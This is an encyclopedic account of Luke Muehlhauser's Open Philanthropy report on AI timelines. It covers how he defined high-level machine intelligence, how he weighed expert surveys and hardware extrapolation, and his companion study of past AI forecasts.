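# Luke Muehlhauser's Open Philanthropy report "What Do We Know about AI Timelines?" (2015–2016)

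## Why Open Philanthropy asked about AI timelines in 2015

*What Do We Know about AI Timelines?* (2015) is a short review of the evidence on when advanced artificial intelligence might arrive. Luke Muehlhauser, a research analyst, wrote it for the Open Philanthropy Project, an American grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. AI timelines are estimates of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. Forecasters usually give them as probabilities by year, such as a 10% chance by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2060. Muehlhauser concluded that people knew "very little" about them. Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky nonetheless announced in May 2016, in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that the organization planned to make AI risk a major priority that year.

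A grantmaker choosing between causes needs some view on AI timelines, because the value of early safety research depends on how far away advanced AI is. If it is 80 years away, research funded in 2015 may achieve little, since the people who matter will be working later, on machines that nobody in 2015 can picture. If it is 15 years away and a research field takes a decade to build, work on building the field should already have started.

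In *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, a GiveWell write-up from August 2015, the grantmaker's staff said the largest risks were probably at least a couple of decades off. Others might therefore do the most important work later, when the dangers were closer and easier to understand, making early efforts redundant. But the staff also saw reasons to start early. In a recent survey, many AI researchers had given a 10% chance of machines that could do most human jobs within ten years. A safety field might need years to mature before such machines existed. Even if they took decades to arrive, whoever shaped the field early might still affect how it turned out. Some of the research would also help with nearer problems such as surveillance and autonomous weapons, and only this last reason is largely independent of timelines.

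*Is now the time to do something about AI?* (2016), by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, took the great uncertainty in Muehlhauser's report as a reason to act. The range of possible dates was so wide that it left a significant probability on the next 20 years, which the charity compared to hearing of a 10% chance that aliens would reach Earth in that time. Much of the argument's appeal is that it needs no confident central estimate, but it does need some basis for the probability it puts on early dates. A forecaster who spreads probability across the whole century for lack of better information will put some of it on the next 20 years for almost any technology. Open Philanthropy had the same difficulty with the survey's 10% figure, because its staff had not vetted the researchers' judgements and expected that doing so would be hard. The first question on their list for further investigation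 was whether anyone could get a better sense of how imminent advanced AI was. Muehlhauser took up that question two months later.

### The grantmaker and the field it was looking at

Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded in 2007. GiveWell looked for charities with strong evidence behind them, mostly ones serving the global poor. It also worked with Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, on a separate effort called GiveWell Labs, which considered a much wider range of causes. In August 2014 the partners renamed this effort the Open Philanthropy Project. Karnofsky explained in *Open Philanthropy Project (formerly GiveWell Labs)* (2014) that the new name was only a brand at that point. The people doing the work still belonged to GiveWell or Good Ventures, and the project did not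 begin operating independently until 2017, so its early documents, including Muehlhauser's report, first appeared on GiveWell's website.

The project compared causes by how much was at stake, how much a donor could help, and how crowded the field already was. In March 2015, GiveWell's *Open Philanthropy Project update* ranked global catastrophic risks and put biosecurity first. AI came in the next group, alongside research on geoengineering and on geomagnetic storms. Risks in this group had to pose a substantial threat of massive disruption to civilisation within the next century, and there had to be useful preparatory work that nobody was yet funding. Past geomagnetic storms give some evidence of how often they strike, but the chance of an AI catastrophe within the century depends first on whether anyone builds AI capable of causing one by then.

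In 2014 Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, published *Superintelligence*, which argued in detail that machines far more intelligent than people could escape human control. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a small nonprofit in Boston, held a conference on the subject and followed it with an open letter that many prominent machine learning researchers signed. Elon Musk then gave the institute $10 million for research grants. GiveWell called the conference "a major update" and judged work on AI risk highly important, but was unsure how much Musk's money left for another donor to fund.

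The August write-up was what GiveWell called a shallow overview, done in a fixed amount of time to decide what deserved a closer look. It described as plausible that people would build systems this century able to perform many or all human cognitive tasks. It raised two broad concerns, that people might use such systems as weapons or tools of social control, and that someone might lose control of a powerful system whose goals conflicted with human interests. The first uncertainty it listed was how soon any of this could happen.

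The write-up identified very few organisations working on the problem. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that does mathematical research on AI safety, had revenue of $1,237,557 in 2014. The Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's group at Oxford, had a budget of about $1 million for 2013. The other three organisations in the table were too new to have figures: the Future of Life Institute itself, a centre for the study of existential risk at Cambridge, and a Stanford project planned to run for a hundred years. Musk's gift was more than four times MIRI's revenue and the Future of Humanity Institute's budget combined. It still fell well short of the nearly $100 million requested in the more than 300 applications that the Future of Life Institute received.

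That gap helped settle the worry about crowding. In September, GiveWell's *Open Philanthropy Project update* (2015) reported a grant of about $1.2 million towards the institute's programme and said that the staff had since raised the priority of AI risk. They had begun working with a contractor on a deeper investigation of the field and were considering a full-time hire. Muehlhauser's study of timelines came out a month later as one input to that investigation, when the staff were already leaning towards doing more.

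### Muehlhauser before the report

Muehlhauser already worked in the small field that Open Philanthropy was studying. He had been MIRI's executive director since 2011, and in *A fond farewell and a new Executive Director* (2015) he announced that he was leaving for a research position at GiveWell, starting on June 1. He said he would keep supporting MIRI financially and as a close adviser. He later led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance and policy.

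Muehlhauser's published views before 2015 do not fit very well with a bias towards early dates for advanced AI. A reader might reasonably suspect such a bias because he had spent four years running MIRI, an organisation whose work presupposes that advanced AI is coming and is dangerous. But in May 2013, during a week when several journalists were writing that machines would match human intelligence by about 2040, he published *When Will AI Be Created?* on MIRI's site and declined to endorse their date or any other.

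The essay's reasoning survives in a summary, *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, written for an online reading group on Bostrom's book. Muehlhauser suspected that surveys of experts over-sampled optimists, and research on expert judgement suggested that experts are bad at this kind of prediction. Extrapolating the growth of computing power would probably fail too, because AI also needs software, which looked like the bottleneck, and progress in software was uneven and hard to measure. Events such as a collapse of society or a sudden change in the incentives to build AI might speed up or slow down progress. He concluded that nobody should be confident that human-level AI would take less than 30 years, or that it would take more than a hundred. He thought forecasters could improve, for example by making numerical predictions, combining many people's estimates, or naming in advance the developments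 that would show which course events were taking.

The 2015 report revisits the topic with newer data. Muehlhauser had already argued for wide uncertainty, so he was unlikely to overstate his confidence in a date, and perhaps also unlikely to be persuaded to give up his doubts.

### What the report set out to forecast

Muehlhauser chose to forecast capabilities, meaning what machines can do, rather than the technical solutions that might let them do it. He reasoned that the benefits and dangers come mostly from capabilities, and that capabilities are probably easier to predict over long periods because economic incentives influence them more strongly. His example was that it is easier to estimate how much computation a given sum will buy in 20 years than to say which chip architecture will supply it, because buyers want cheap computation and mostly do not care where it comes from.

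For the capability itself he started from the notion of high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI, which Müller and Bostrom used in their survey *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a short version of which had appeared in 2014. They meant AI able to do most of the jobs people do, and to do them no worse than a typical person would. "Most" and "typical" leave a good deal open, so Muehlhauser offered a tighter version in four parts. An HLMI is a machine that can

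- for 95% of the occupations that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics currently lists,
- perform at least as well as the median-skilled person paid to do the job,
- after no more than 6 months of training,
- at no more than 10,000 times what that person costs.

The cost ceiling is surprisingly high. For a job that pays $50,000 a year, a machine could cost $500 million a year and still pass. Passing would therefore show that someone can build such a machine, but it would be little evidence that an employer would want one. The test also demands breadth. The Bureau's list covers roofers and nurses as well as accountants, so a system that could only work on a computer would fail, however clever it was. That makes HLMI a higher bar than the "cognitive tasks" of the August write-up, at least for physical work.

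Muehlhauser did not claim that these numbers suited every purpose, and he sketched two variants to show how much the choice of numbers matters. Someone interested mainly in unemployment would care about cost, while someone worried about losing control of AI would care about a handful of dangerous skills, such as AI research, computer security, negotiation and intelligence analysis.

| | HLMI | Job-loss variant | Loss-of-control variant |
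|---|---|---|---|
| Occupations | 95% of those on the US list | 70% | A chosen few, such as AI research and computer security |
| Standard to match | Median-skilled worker | Median-skilled worker | Worker at the 90th percentile of skill |
| Training allowed | 6 months | 12 months | 1 month |
| Cost allowed | 10,000 times the human's | Same as the human's | Any |

An answer to one of these questions does not settle the others. A machine that did every job on the list at 5,000 times the human wage would count as HLMI but put hardly anyone out of work, while one that did 70% of jobs at human wages would transform the labour market without counting as HLMI. The loss-of-control variant could come true while AI was useless at most occupations, and it is arguably the most relevant of the three to a funder worried about catastrophe. Muehlhauser kept HLMI as the main target, presumably because it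 was closest to the questions in existing surveys.

Muehlhauser complained that forecasters rarely said precisely what level of ability they had in mind. If one expert names 2040 and another names 2080, they may disagree about the pace of progress, or they may agree about the pace but have different levels of ability in mind, and averaging their dates does not show which.

Any test of this form dates the arrival of HLMI by the last occupation needed to reach the 95% mark, but AI does not reach human level at every job at once. If it matches the median translator 15 years before it matches the median plumber, translation systems will have improved further in those 15 years. Muehlhauser therefore expected AI to be vastly superhuman at many or most other jobs by the time it reached human level at the last one. The argument assumes that the dates are well spread out and that AI keeps improving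 at a job after reaching human level. Both seem likely, although neither is guaranteed for every job.

Muehlhauser tentatively concluded that, to people living through the change, AI might seem to "woosh" past most milestones of this kind. If machines become very good at AI research well before they master the last few occupations, they can speed up progress on the rest. If the skills that matter for AI research come last, machines would reach the other milestones without that speedup, though he thought a very fast rise might still follow. He left the question open, and pointed readers to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky for the case that AI would quickly surpass human ability and to the researcher Katja Grace for an argument that the transition could be slow. Open Philanthropy noted in its August write-up that chess programs took decades to go from the level of the top few tens of thousands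 of players to beating everyone. That history is consistent with Muehlhauser's point about uneven abilities, but it gives some support to the slow view over the "woosh".

### How he put it together

Muehlhauser said he had not done a literature search. He had followed the small field of HLMI forecasting closely since 2011 and felt he already knew where to find most of the best recent work. Much of it came from AI Impacts, a project on which Grace and Paul Christiano had been publishing. AI Impacts pages make up 22 of the 48 entries in the original list of sources. They include Grace's *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, a May 2015 post that draws on a large collection of past predictions about human-level AI.

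MIRI had assembled that collection, AI Impacts cleaned it up, and Muehlhauser, who had recently left MIRI, relied on the result. AI Impacts also built on earlier forecasting work by MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute, and the futurists Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec. So few people worked on the subject that some circularity was hard to avoid, and Muehlhauser was open about whose work he was using. Still, the report is an informed insider's summary of a literature he already knew. A systematic search might have found relevant work by people outside this group, in economics or the study of technological change, and readers can't tell how much he missed.

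The report first appeared on October 12, 2015, and Muehlhauser updated it in April, May and July 2016. The version now on Coefficient Giving's website lists all four dates.

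## The report's evidence and verdict

### Expert surveys

Muehlhauser began with expert surveys and set nearly all of them aside. In some, most participants were not AI scientists. In others, they were mainly researchers or enthusiasts who already worked on HLMI, or the organisers had chosen them without an objective rule, for instance because they attended a certain conference. The only sample without any of these problems came from Müller and Bostrom, who in May 2013 wrote to the 100 most-cited living authors in AI and received 29 replies.

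The same survey also went to three other groups and drew 170 replies across all four. The largest group, 72 people, came from a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), whose participants want the field to return to building machines with broad, human-like ability. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) notes that this group was the most willing to answer and typically gave earlier dates. Muehlhauser's choice of sample therefore made some difference. The median year for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2050 among the most-cited authors, compared with 2040 for both the AGI group and all respondents together.

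| Chance that HLMI exists | Median year | Mean year | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2024 | 2034 | 33 years |
| 50% | 2050 | 2072 | 110 years |
| 90% | 2070 | 2168 | 342 years |

The means are later than the medians because a few people named very distant years, and the form accepted any year up to 5000. Muehlhauser read the medians as a strong prediction of HLMI within 50 years, and the spread as a sign of wide disagreement.

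The medians probably make expert forecasts look earlier than they were. Müller and Bostrom let people answer "never" but left those answers out of the averages. Across all four groups, 28 of the 170 respondents said the chance would never reach 90%, and counting those as very late answers would make the 90% median later. Müller and Bostrom also told respondents to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption", so the dates don't account for a war or collapse that stops research.

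Müller and Bostrom randomly picked 17 of the 71 authors who had not replied and pressed them by email. Two answered, and their dates for a 50% chance averaged about 2025, well before the rest of the group's. Muehlhauser called this some evidence, though not much, against a large bias towards early dates. It is very weak evidence, since the other 15 still didn't reply, and people who think the whole question is confused may be the hardest to persuade to reply. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, invited as part of another group, refused to answer because he considered the questionnaire biased and a waste of time.

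Muehlhauser wanted someone to repeat the survey every three to five years, with more effort to get replies and perhaps with the 300 most-cited scientists. He also suggested a Delphi exercise, in which participants see one another's answers and reasons and then revise their own. It would bring together people who had thought about timelines for years and AI scientists who had given very different dates.

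### Why the forecasts cluster

AI Impacts' *Predictions of Human-Level AI Timelines* counted around 1,300 public predictions, including survey answers, and found that the medians for predictions made since 2000 mostly fell between 2030 and 2055. Grace (2015) plotted most of these predictions on one chart in *Update on all the AI predictions*, where recent surveys cluster between 2040 and 2050.

Grace found three common criticisms of AI forecasts weak: that people always place AI twenty years away, that they place it just before their own deaths, and that AI researchers have always been too optimistic. Muehlhauser mostly agreed, but he kept a milder version of the first. He suggested that people with no idea when a technology will arrive may tend to say 10 to 50 years, because less than 10 seems too soon when nobody can see a path to it, and more than 50 seems overconfident unless the forecaster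 has a specific obstacle in mind. He judged by eye from Grace's chart that the median forecast date had moved later by about one year for every year that passed.

A rough numerical check is consistent with what he saw. If forecasters had kept predicting the same date, their predicted waits should have shrunk over time. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* found almost no relationship between the date of a prediction and the predicted wait (a correlation of 0.13), and predictions from before and after 2000 had very similar waits. But most of the data came from the last decade or two. The six predictions from before 1980 all had waits shorter than the overall median of 30 years, so the pattern may not hold further back.

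A constant wait does not prove that the forecasters were biased, since someone who thinks a breakthrough is equally likely in any year will give the same waiting time in 1995 and in 2015. But it does suggest that they were learning little about the date, which weakens one of Muehlhauser's reasons for giving the surveys some weight. He argued that the surveys must carry some information, because experts could have agreed that HLMI was at least a century away and did not. If people avoid naming distant dates regardless of what they know, we would not expect even experts who knew nothing to agree on this.

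Grace also found little reasoning behind the predictions, and guessed that most were close to gut reactions. Like Muehlhauser, she complained that forecasters had different events in mind. Optimists are also more likely to enter the field, and AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* expected this to move median estimates earlier by "less than a few decades". Even a bias within that limit could be large, since the median date is itself only a few decades away. She concluded that the predictions were somewhat informative and that few better sources existed, which is close to Muehlhauser's position.

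### How good experts are at this kind of forecast

Muehlhauser cited two studies of forecasting as grounds for caution. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) wrote that experts tend to perform well when a task repeats, can be broken into parts, and soon shows them whether their judgement was right. HLMI has never been built before, and someone who predicts it for 2050 will wait decades to find out whether they were right. Experts could still break the problem into parts or test themselves on interim predictions, but a surprisingly large number did neither.

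The same paper examined 95 dated predictions. It found no sign that people tend to predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. It found weak evidence that predictions cluster about twenty years out. Its most quoted finding, that expert and non-expert predictions were indistinguishable, turned out to be a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that the analysis had apparently confused a spreadsheet column recording how someone reached a prediction with one recording whether that person was an expert. The futurist Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016), in a post of the same title, confirmed the mistake and attributed it to a misunderstanding about how he had coded the data.

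Armstrong then sorted the predictions by group, and Grace published the results. AGI researchers had placed AI 10 to 25 years away in 54% of their predictions, while other AI researchers had done so in 27%. The tendency to predict AI in about twenty years therefore looks much weaker among other AI researchers, though the data are sparse. In July 2016 Muehlhauser removed the claim about experts and novices from a passage he had quoted from Grace. This did not affect his own argument, which he had based on the conditions for good expert judgement rather than on the faulty comparison.

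The other study was Carie Mullins's 2012 review for the US Defense Department, which Muehlhauser called the most exhaustive he had seen. The review's analysts extracted 2,279 technology forecasts from old documents and checked 1,055 of them against later events, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), a journal article on the research, reported that of nine attributes tested, only the method and the time horizon had a significant effect on accuracy. Experts did best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods did best at predicting when. Forecasts over longer periods were less accurate.

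Muehlhauser used this finding to move from surveys to trends, asking what the trends imply about HLMI if quantitative methods are better at timing. He later came to trust such studies less. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), he complained that forecasts in these collections vary in difficulty, and said he was not convinced by the random guesses Fye and colleagues used as a baseline. Without a fair baseline, a method can score well because people use it on easier questions. He commissioned a follow-up on long-range forecasts from the same researchers and found that hard to learn from too.

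### Hardware extrapolation

Forecasters usually extrapolated the falling price of computation. Hardware extrapolation starts with an estimate of how many operations per second the human brain performs. The forecaster then projects the price of computing power to find the year when that much becomes affordable. This gives a date for a computer as powerful as a brain, which is a date for HLMI only if suitable software exists by then.

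Muehlhauser took his examples from AI Impacts, and they disagree widely:

- A method associated with the roboticist Hans Moravec implied that computing power equal to a brain's was already available for about $3 an hour. Moravec himself predicted in 2009 that a $1,000 machine of that power was 20 to 30 years away, so between 2029 and 2039.
- Estimates from a workshop on brain emulation, which means copying a brain's workings in software, implied that an AI might compete with a person earning $100 an hour in 2027, 2043 or 2055, depending on the assumptions.
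- Two further estimates put the key date at around 2019 and between 2042 and 2087.

Much of the spread in dates comes from estimates of the brain's computation, which differ by many orders of magnitude. If the price of computation halves every two years, a thousandfold difference between two estimates separates their dates by about 20 years, and a millionfold difference by about 40.

Muehlhauser also objected that the brain does not work much like a computer, so a count of operations may be the wrong comparison. He added that good algorithms can make up for weak hardware, and vice versa, so no single amount of computing power marks the arrival of HLMI. Most AI scientists he had spoken to shared his 2013 view that software was the bottleneck. He quoted the example that people had probably had computers as powerful as a honeybee's brain for quite a while, but nobody could build a tiny robot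 that finds its own energy outdoors and builds a home with others. Some forecasters added years for the difficulty of software, but every such adjustment he had seen looked to him like a guess.

In a related criticism, Armstrong and Sotala distinguished progress by "grind", the steady work of many engineers, from progress that needs a new insight. Chips get cheaper mostly through grind, which people can forecast fairly well. Insight is much harder to predict, and their example was the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture still unproved when they wrote. An extrapolation from hardware to AI works only if its author first shows that AI needs no new insights, and authors often skipped that step.

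In October 2015 Muehlhauser listed the method's main weaknesses but gave no overall judgement of it. He said that most such exercises had human-level hardware reaching a price of $1 million at some point between a few years before 2015 and about 2055, and he found their agreement with expert opinion interesting. He was much harsher in the April 2016 version, writing that "we are inclined to place very little weight on it" and calling the agreement only "a bit interesting". He added that hardware and software are difficult to separate, because recent advances in deep learning owed much to the match between certain algorithms and graphics chips designed for other purposes.

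He also named perhaps the most important weakness, which is that operations per second are a narrow measure. Advances such as better algorithms can matter enormously without changing it, and he saw "no clear way" to extrapolate them. This was a problem because his evidence on forecasting favoured using trends, and the best-measured trend, in operations per second, did not capture those advances.

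In both versions, Muehlhauser warned that the agreement between hardware dates and surveys was weak confirmation. Moravec's and Kurzweil's extrapolations had been well known for years, and many of the experts may have had them in mind when they answered. The agreement would be unimpressive even if the two were independent, because hardware dates that run from "already" to 2087 will agree with almost any survey. The report's conclusion nevertheless stayed the same in April 2016, citing both hardware trends and surveys as weak support for HLMI this century, though by then most of that support came from the surveys.

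### A lower bound from missing abilities

Muehlhauser's third method gives only an earliest date for HLMI. The forecaster lists what current AI cannot do, then estimates the shortest path from there to HLMI. For example, a forecaster might argue that HLMI needs hierarchical planning, long-term memory and a way to combine logical reasoning with statistical learning, that nobody is close to any of these, and that HLMI must therefore be at least 20 years away.

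His other illustration used video games. In 2015 the most general AI system could not yet beat every game for the Atari 2600, a 1970s console. A forecaster who uses games as a benchmark might expect human-level play on every PlayStation 3 game to take at least 15 more years, and start to take notice when a machine beats *Grand Theft Auto V* using only the pixels on the screen.

The list of missing abilities can be quite objective, but Muehlhauser had not seen anyone estimate the years needed to develop them using much more than intuition. The method also tends to treat each missing ability as a separate problem. If one advance supplies several at once, the lower bound is too late.

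Even so, Muehlhauser relied partly on this reasoning for his firmest forecast, in which he "confidently" predicted that HLMI would not arrive within 10 years. The most-cited scientists had given it a 10% chance by 2024. He may have agreed with them, since he did not say how probable "confidently" meant, and 90% would match their answer. But he was confident because of his own sense of how far away the missing abilities were.

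### Disruptions

All of these methods assume that the future is reasonably continuous with the past. Muehlhauser repeated a list of possible disruptions from his 2013 essay. Moore's law, the regular growth in the number of transistors on a chip, might end. Researchers might use up the easy discoveries, or people might decide not to go ahead because of safety concerns. Progress might instead speed up if neuroscientists worked out the brain's algorithms for general intelligence, enhanced humans did science faster, or quantum computing helped.

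One item on the list, a tipping point in the incentives to develop AI, seemed in retrospect to have been happening as Muehlhauser wrote it. He cited Berkeley AI scientist Stuart Russell's explanation that once an application such as speech recognition works well enough to sell, even a small improvement is worth a lot of money, so companies fund more research, which brings further improvements. Russell thought industry had probably invested more in AI in the previous five years than governments had since the field began.

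If that was right, the field's past pace was a poor guide to its future, because most of its progress had come on small budgets. A forecaster who extrapolated from that pace would tend to predict dates that were too late, unless the field ran into problems that extra money couldn't solve. Muehlhauser did not estimate the size of this effect or assign a probability to any of the disruptions. They made him more uncertain, but he did not shift his estimate by any stated amount.

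### Why experts disagree

Muehlhauser wanted to trace disagreements about dates to disagreements about particular inputs, such as the rate of progress in algorithms, but he found that almost no forecaster gave enough detail to do this. Experts mentioned surveys or hardware trends, but they always relied partly on intuition that they had not put into words and perhaps could not.

When Muehlhauser discussed AI timelines with people who disagreed with him, he sometimes changed their minds about an apparent reason for the disagreement, such as the significance of past failed forecasts or how to account for the field's long years of low investment. Even then, their overall estimates rarely changed. He suspected that these reasons were "epiphenomenal", meaning that they accompanied the estimates without producing them, and added that the same might be true of the reasons for his own forecasts.

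A more charitable explanation is that an estimate based on a dozen considerations should not move far when one of them changes, particularly if the person's range is already a century wide. Muehlhauser reported impressions from occasional conversations, which are not enough to tell which explanation is right. Either way, refuting a forecaster's stated argument shows little about whether the date is wrong.

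### The verdict

Muehlhauser concluded that we know "very little" about AI timelines, though surveys and hardware trends weakly suggested to him that HLMI would probably arrive during the 21st century. He thought that both experts and laypeople should give only very wide intervals for its arrival. His own 70% interval was "something like 10–120 years", or roughly 2025 to 2135. He showed no calculation deriving those numbers from the evidence, so the interval is best read as his considered judgement of that evidence.

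Muehlhauser called his estimate "unstable and uncertain" and explained both words in a note. By unstable, he meant that if he forgot the estimate and someone asked again, he would probably give a different one, such as 15 to 90 years or 10 to 150. By uncertain, he meant that he had little confidence in the probabilities themselves. He might give a 50% chance both to a fair coin landing heads and to a major European war in the next 40 years, but he knew why the coin's figure was right and had no clear sense of how to work out the figure for the war. He mentioned formal models of this second kind of uncertainty but said he had not studied them closely enough to endorse any.

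The interval also leaves the probability of HLMI in the near term unclear, and the near term mattered most to a funder. Muehlhauser did not say how he would distribute the 70% within the range, or how he would divide the remaining 30% between dates before 2025 and dates after 2135. An even split of the 30% would put 15% on the first ten years, which is fairly high given his confident prediction that HLMI would not arrive in that time. Spreading the 70% evenly over the years in the range gives about a 6% chance of HLMI between 2025 and 2035. Giving equal probability to each doubling of the wait from 2015 instead raises the chance for that decade to about 20%.

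## The 2016 study of past forecasts and the decision to prioritise AI

*What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser 2016), a companion to the timelines report, examines a common objection to forecasts of advanced AI, which is that researchers in the 1960s wrongly expected thinking machines within a few decades, so perhaps we should discount what researchers say now. Muehlhauser published the study in May 2016 and updated it in September.

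Muehlhauser read or skimmed several histories of AI and found the original sources of many published predictions to read them in context. He also asked himself what he would have believed if he had been forecasting at the time. He quoted his sources at length and described the work as incomplete and unsystematic.

### The early hype

Muehlhauser placed the peak of AI hype between 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field, and 1973. Some of the founders seemed to expect something like HLMI within a couple of decades. Herbert Simon said in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating AI within a generation. The mathematician I.J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would be designing better machines by 1978, and by 1970 he had moved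 his estimate for an "ultraintelligent" machine to about 1994, give or take ten years. Some of the optimism came from chess, because some early researchers thought that playing it well relied on the same principles as all other intelligent behaviour, so a program that mastered chess would be most of the way to general intelligence.

Muehlhauser thought people often exaggerated other famous examples. In 1960 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do". But in the same passage he said people would keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face, so Muehlhauser doubted that Simon meant anything like HLMI.

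The context may not change the meaning that much. Comparative advantage depends on relative costs, so people can have it in some jobs even if machines can do every job. Simon separated what machines could do "technologically" from what would make economic sense, and a machine that could do any job but was too expensive to be worth using would still pass Muehlhauser's test for HLMI. The context does show that Simon expected people to keep working.

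The most extravagant forecast of the period is probably not genuine. In a 1970 *Life* magazine article about Shakey, a robot at Stanford, the journalist Brad Darrach quoted Minsky as predicting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it. Bert Raphael, a researcher who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and wrote that the robot could explore the moon for months, although it could barely get down a straight corridor.

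Minsky later said that he had expected an intelligent machine to take between four and four hundred years. The earliest record Muehlhauser could find of him endorsing that range is from 1981. Minsky's denial of the quotation is convincing, but it is weaker evidence of what he believed in 1970, since three years earlier he had thought one generation would be enough.

Muehlhauser knew of only one expert survey from these years. It was done in 1972 and asked 67 British and American computer scientists in or near the field when they expected machines with adult human intelligence. About 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years, and 42% said later than that. The first group was wrong. The second group's window closed in 2022, and on most readings of "adult human intelligence" they were wrong too. More than half of the respondents were therefore too optimistic, but the largest single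 group was not, which few readers would guess from the famous quotations.

### One false alarm or several

The histories give different dates for the start of the first "AI winter", a slump in funding and interest. Some date it to around 1973, when the US defence research agency DARPA cut its AI funding and a critical report led the British government to end most of its support. Another history treats 1975 to 1985 as boom years. But Muehlhauser's sources all seemed to agree that by the early to mid-1970s most AI researchers had begun to see how hard HLMI would be and become wary of optimistic predictions.

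The next boom came in the early 1980s with expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions on one narrow task. By 1986, one of them was saving the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year, and the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. Muehlhauser called the evidence mixed but thought this excitement was mainly about commercial products, not HLMI. Researchers introduced the term "AI winter" at a 1984 panel, where senior figures urged their colleagues not to oversell the field again.

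If he was right, the field has had one episode of mistaken optimism about HLMI rather than a repeating cycle, and one failure is a weak reason to discount every later forecast. But the evidence for restraint after 1973 is partly a lack of recorded forecasts. Muehlhauser knew of no expert survey on HLMI between 1972 and 2005. He found only three individual forecasts from between 1971 and 1992 in the collection of past predictions that MIRI had commissioned, and all three were extrapolations from computing power. Researchers who published no date may have been cautious, or they may have been privately as optimistic as Simon.

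The collection is also a poor sample of what people thought. Muehlhauser sorted its 65 individual forecasts into four groups:

| Group | Forecasts |
|---|---|
| The earliest AI scientists, before 1971 | 5 |
| A close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s | 18 |
| People whom the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011–2012 | 23 |
| Others | 29 |

These counts add up to 75, not 65. Muehlhauser wrote that the first three groups made up about 70% of the collection. Their 46 forecasts are 71% of 65 but only 61% of 75, so the last count, 29, is probably a misprint for 19. With either total, a few social circles supplied most of the forecasts. MIRI's contractors had searched for them, one of MIRI's founders belonged to the circle of futurists, and most of Kruel's interviews appeared on LessWrong, a website that MIRI had created. Muehlhauser suspected that searchers with contacts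 in machine learning might have found quite different forecasts. He took this as another reason not to draw strong conclusions from patterns in the collection. The same problem weakens both the claim that forecasters are always too optimistic and the replies to it that rest on the same data.

### What a careful observer might have believed

Muehlhauser also wanted to know whether someone in the 1960s could have seen that the optimists were wrong. He read four chapters of a 1961 critique by the librarian Mortimer Taube, found them unpersuasive and stopped. He expected to feel the same about *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, whom some histories treat as badly misinformed. After reading it, Muehlhauser concluded that its criticisms of 1960s AI were largely correct, "for roughly the right reasons". He noted that Dreyfus often wrote that something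 was impossible for a digital computer when he meant that it was impossible with the programming methods of the time. Muehlhauser considered adding a section to explain his verdict but did not have time to write it.

Some sceptics had more standing in the field. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory and had attended the Dartmouth workshop, said at a 1961 event that tasks such as recognising patterns and translating languages might require a different type of computer. At the same event, Minsky and another founder of the field, John McCarthy, argued that progress would be faster. John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs and said he was no expert on computers, told them he was "not at all converted".

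Muehlhauser guessed that he might well have believed the optimists if he had spent fewer than 15 hours on the subject and mostly talked to people like Simon and Minsky. If he had spent more than 40 hours trying to make a serious estimate for a large funder, he thought he would probably have agreed more with Shannon and Pierce. He cannot test this guess, and it favours the kind of work he does as a research analyst at a large funder. He acknowledged that he would never know how Dreyfus reads to someone who has not seen the following 50 years. He might also have assumed at the time that the experts had good reasons for ignoring a philosopher.

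Muehlhauser kept looking for evidence about how well people forecast decades ahead. In 2016 he checked technology forecasts from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. In his 2019 essay on long-range forecasting, he concluded that such exercises teach us little, because the forecasts are often too vague to score and the forecasters rarely said how confident they were.

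### Karnofsky's 10%

The history study appeared in the same month as the post in which Karnofsky announced that AI risk would become a major priority. Karnofsky did not use HLMI as his target. He wrote about transformative AI, meaning AI that brings about a change comparable to, or greater than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because that leaves so much to judgement, he added a more detailed definition, which AI can meet in any of three ways:

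- It could do everything human scientists do, unaided, to develop a technology that drives such a change.
- It could do the work that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of all wages, at roughly the cost of employing people.
- It could drive such a change directly, for example through surveillance or autonomous weapons.

A system that transformed scientific research but could not nurse a patient or mend a roof would count as transformative AI. Karnofsky therefore regarded transformative AI as mostly easier to achieve than HLMI, so survey dates for HLMI would, if anything, be too late for it. This holds for the loose definition of HLMI in Müller and Bostrom's survey if the machines are affordable, but not for Muehlhauser's version, which allows machines far too expensive to change the economy.

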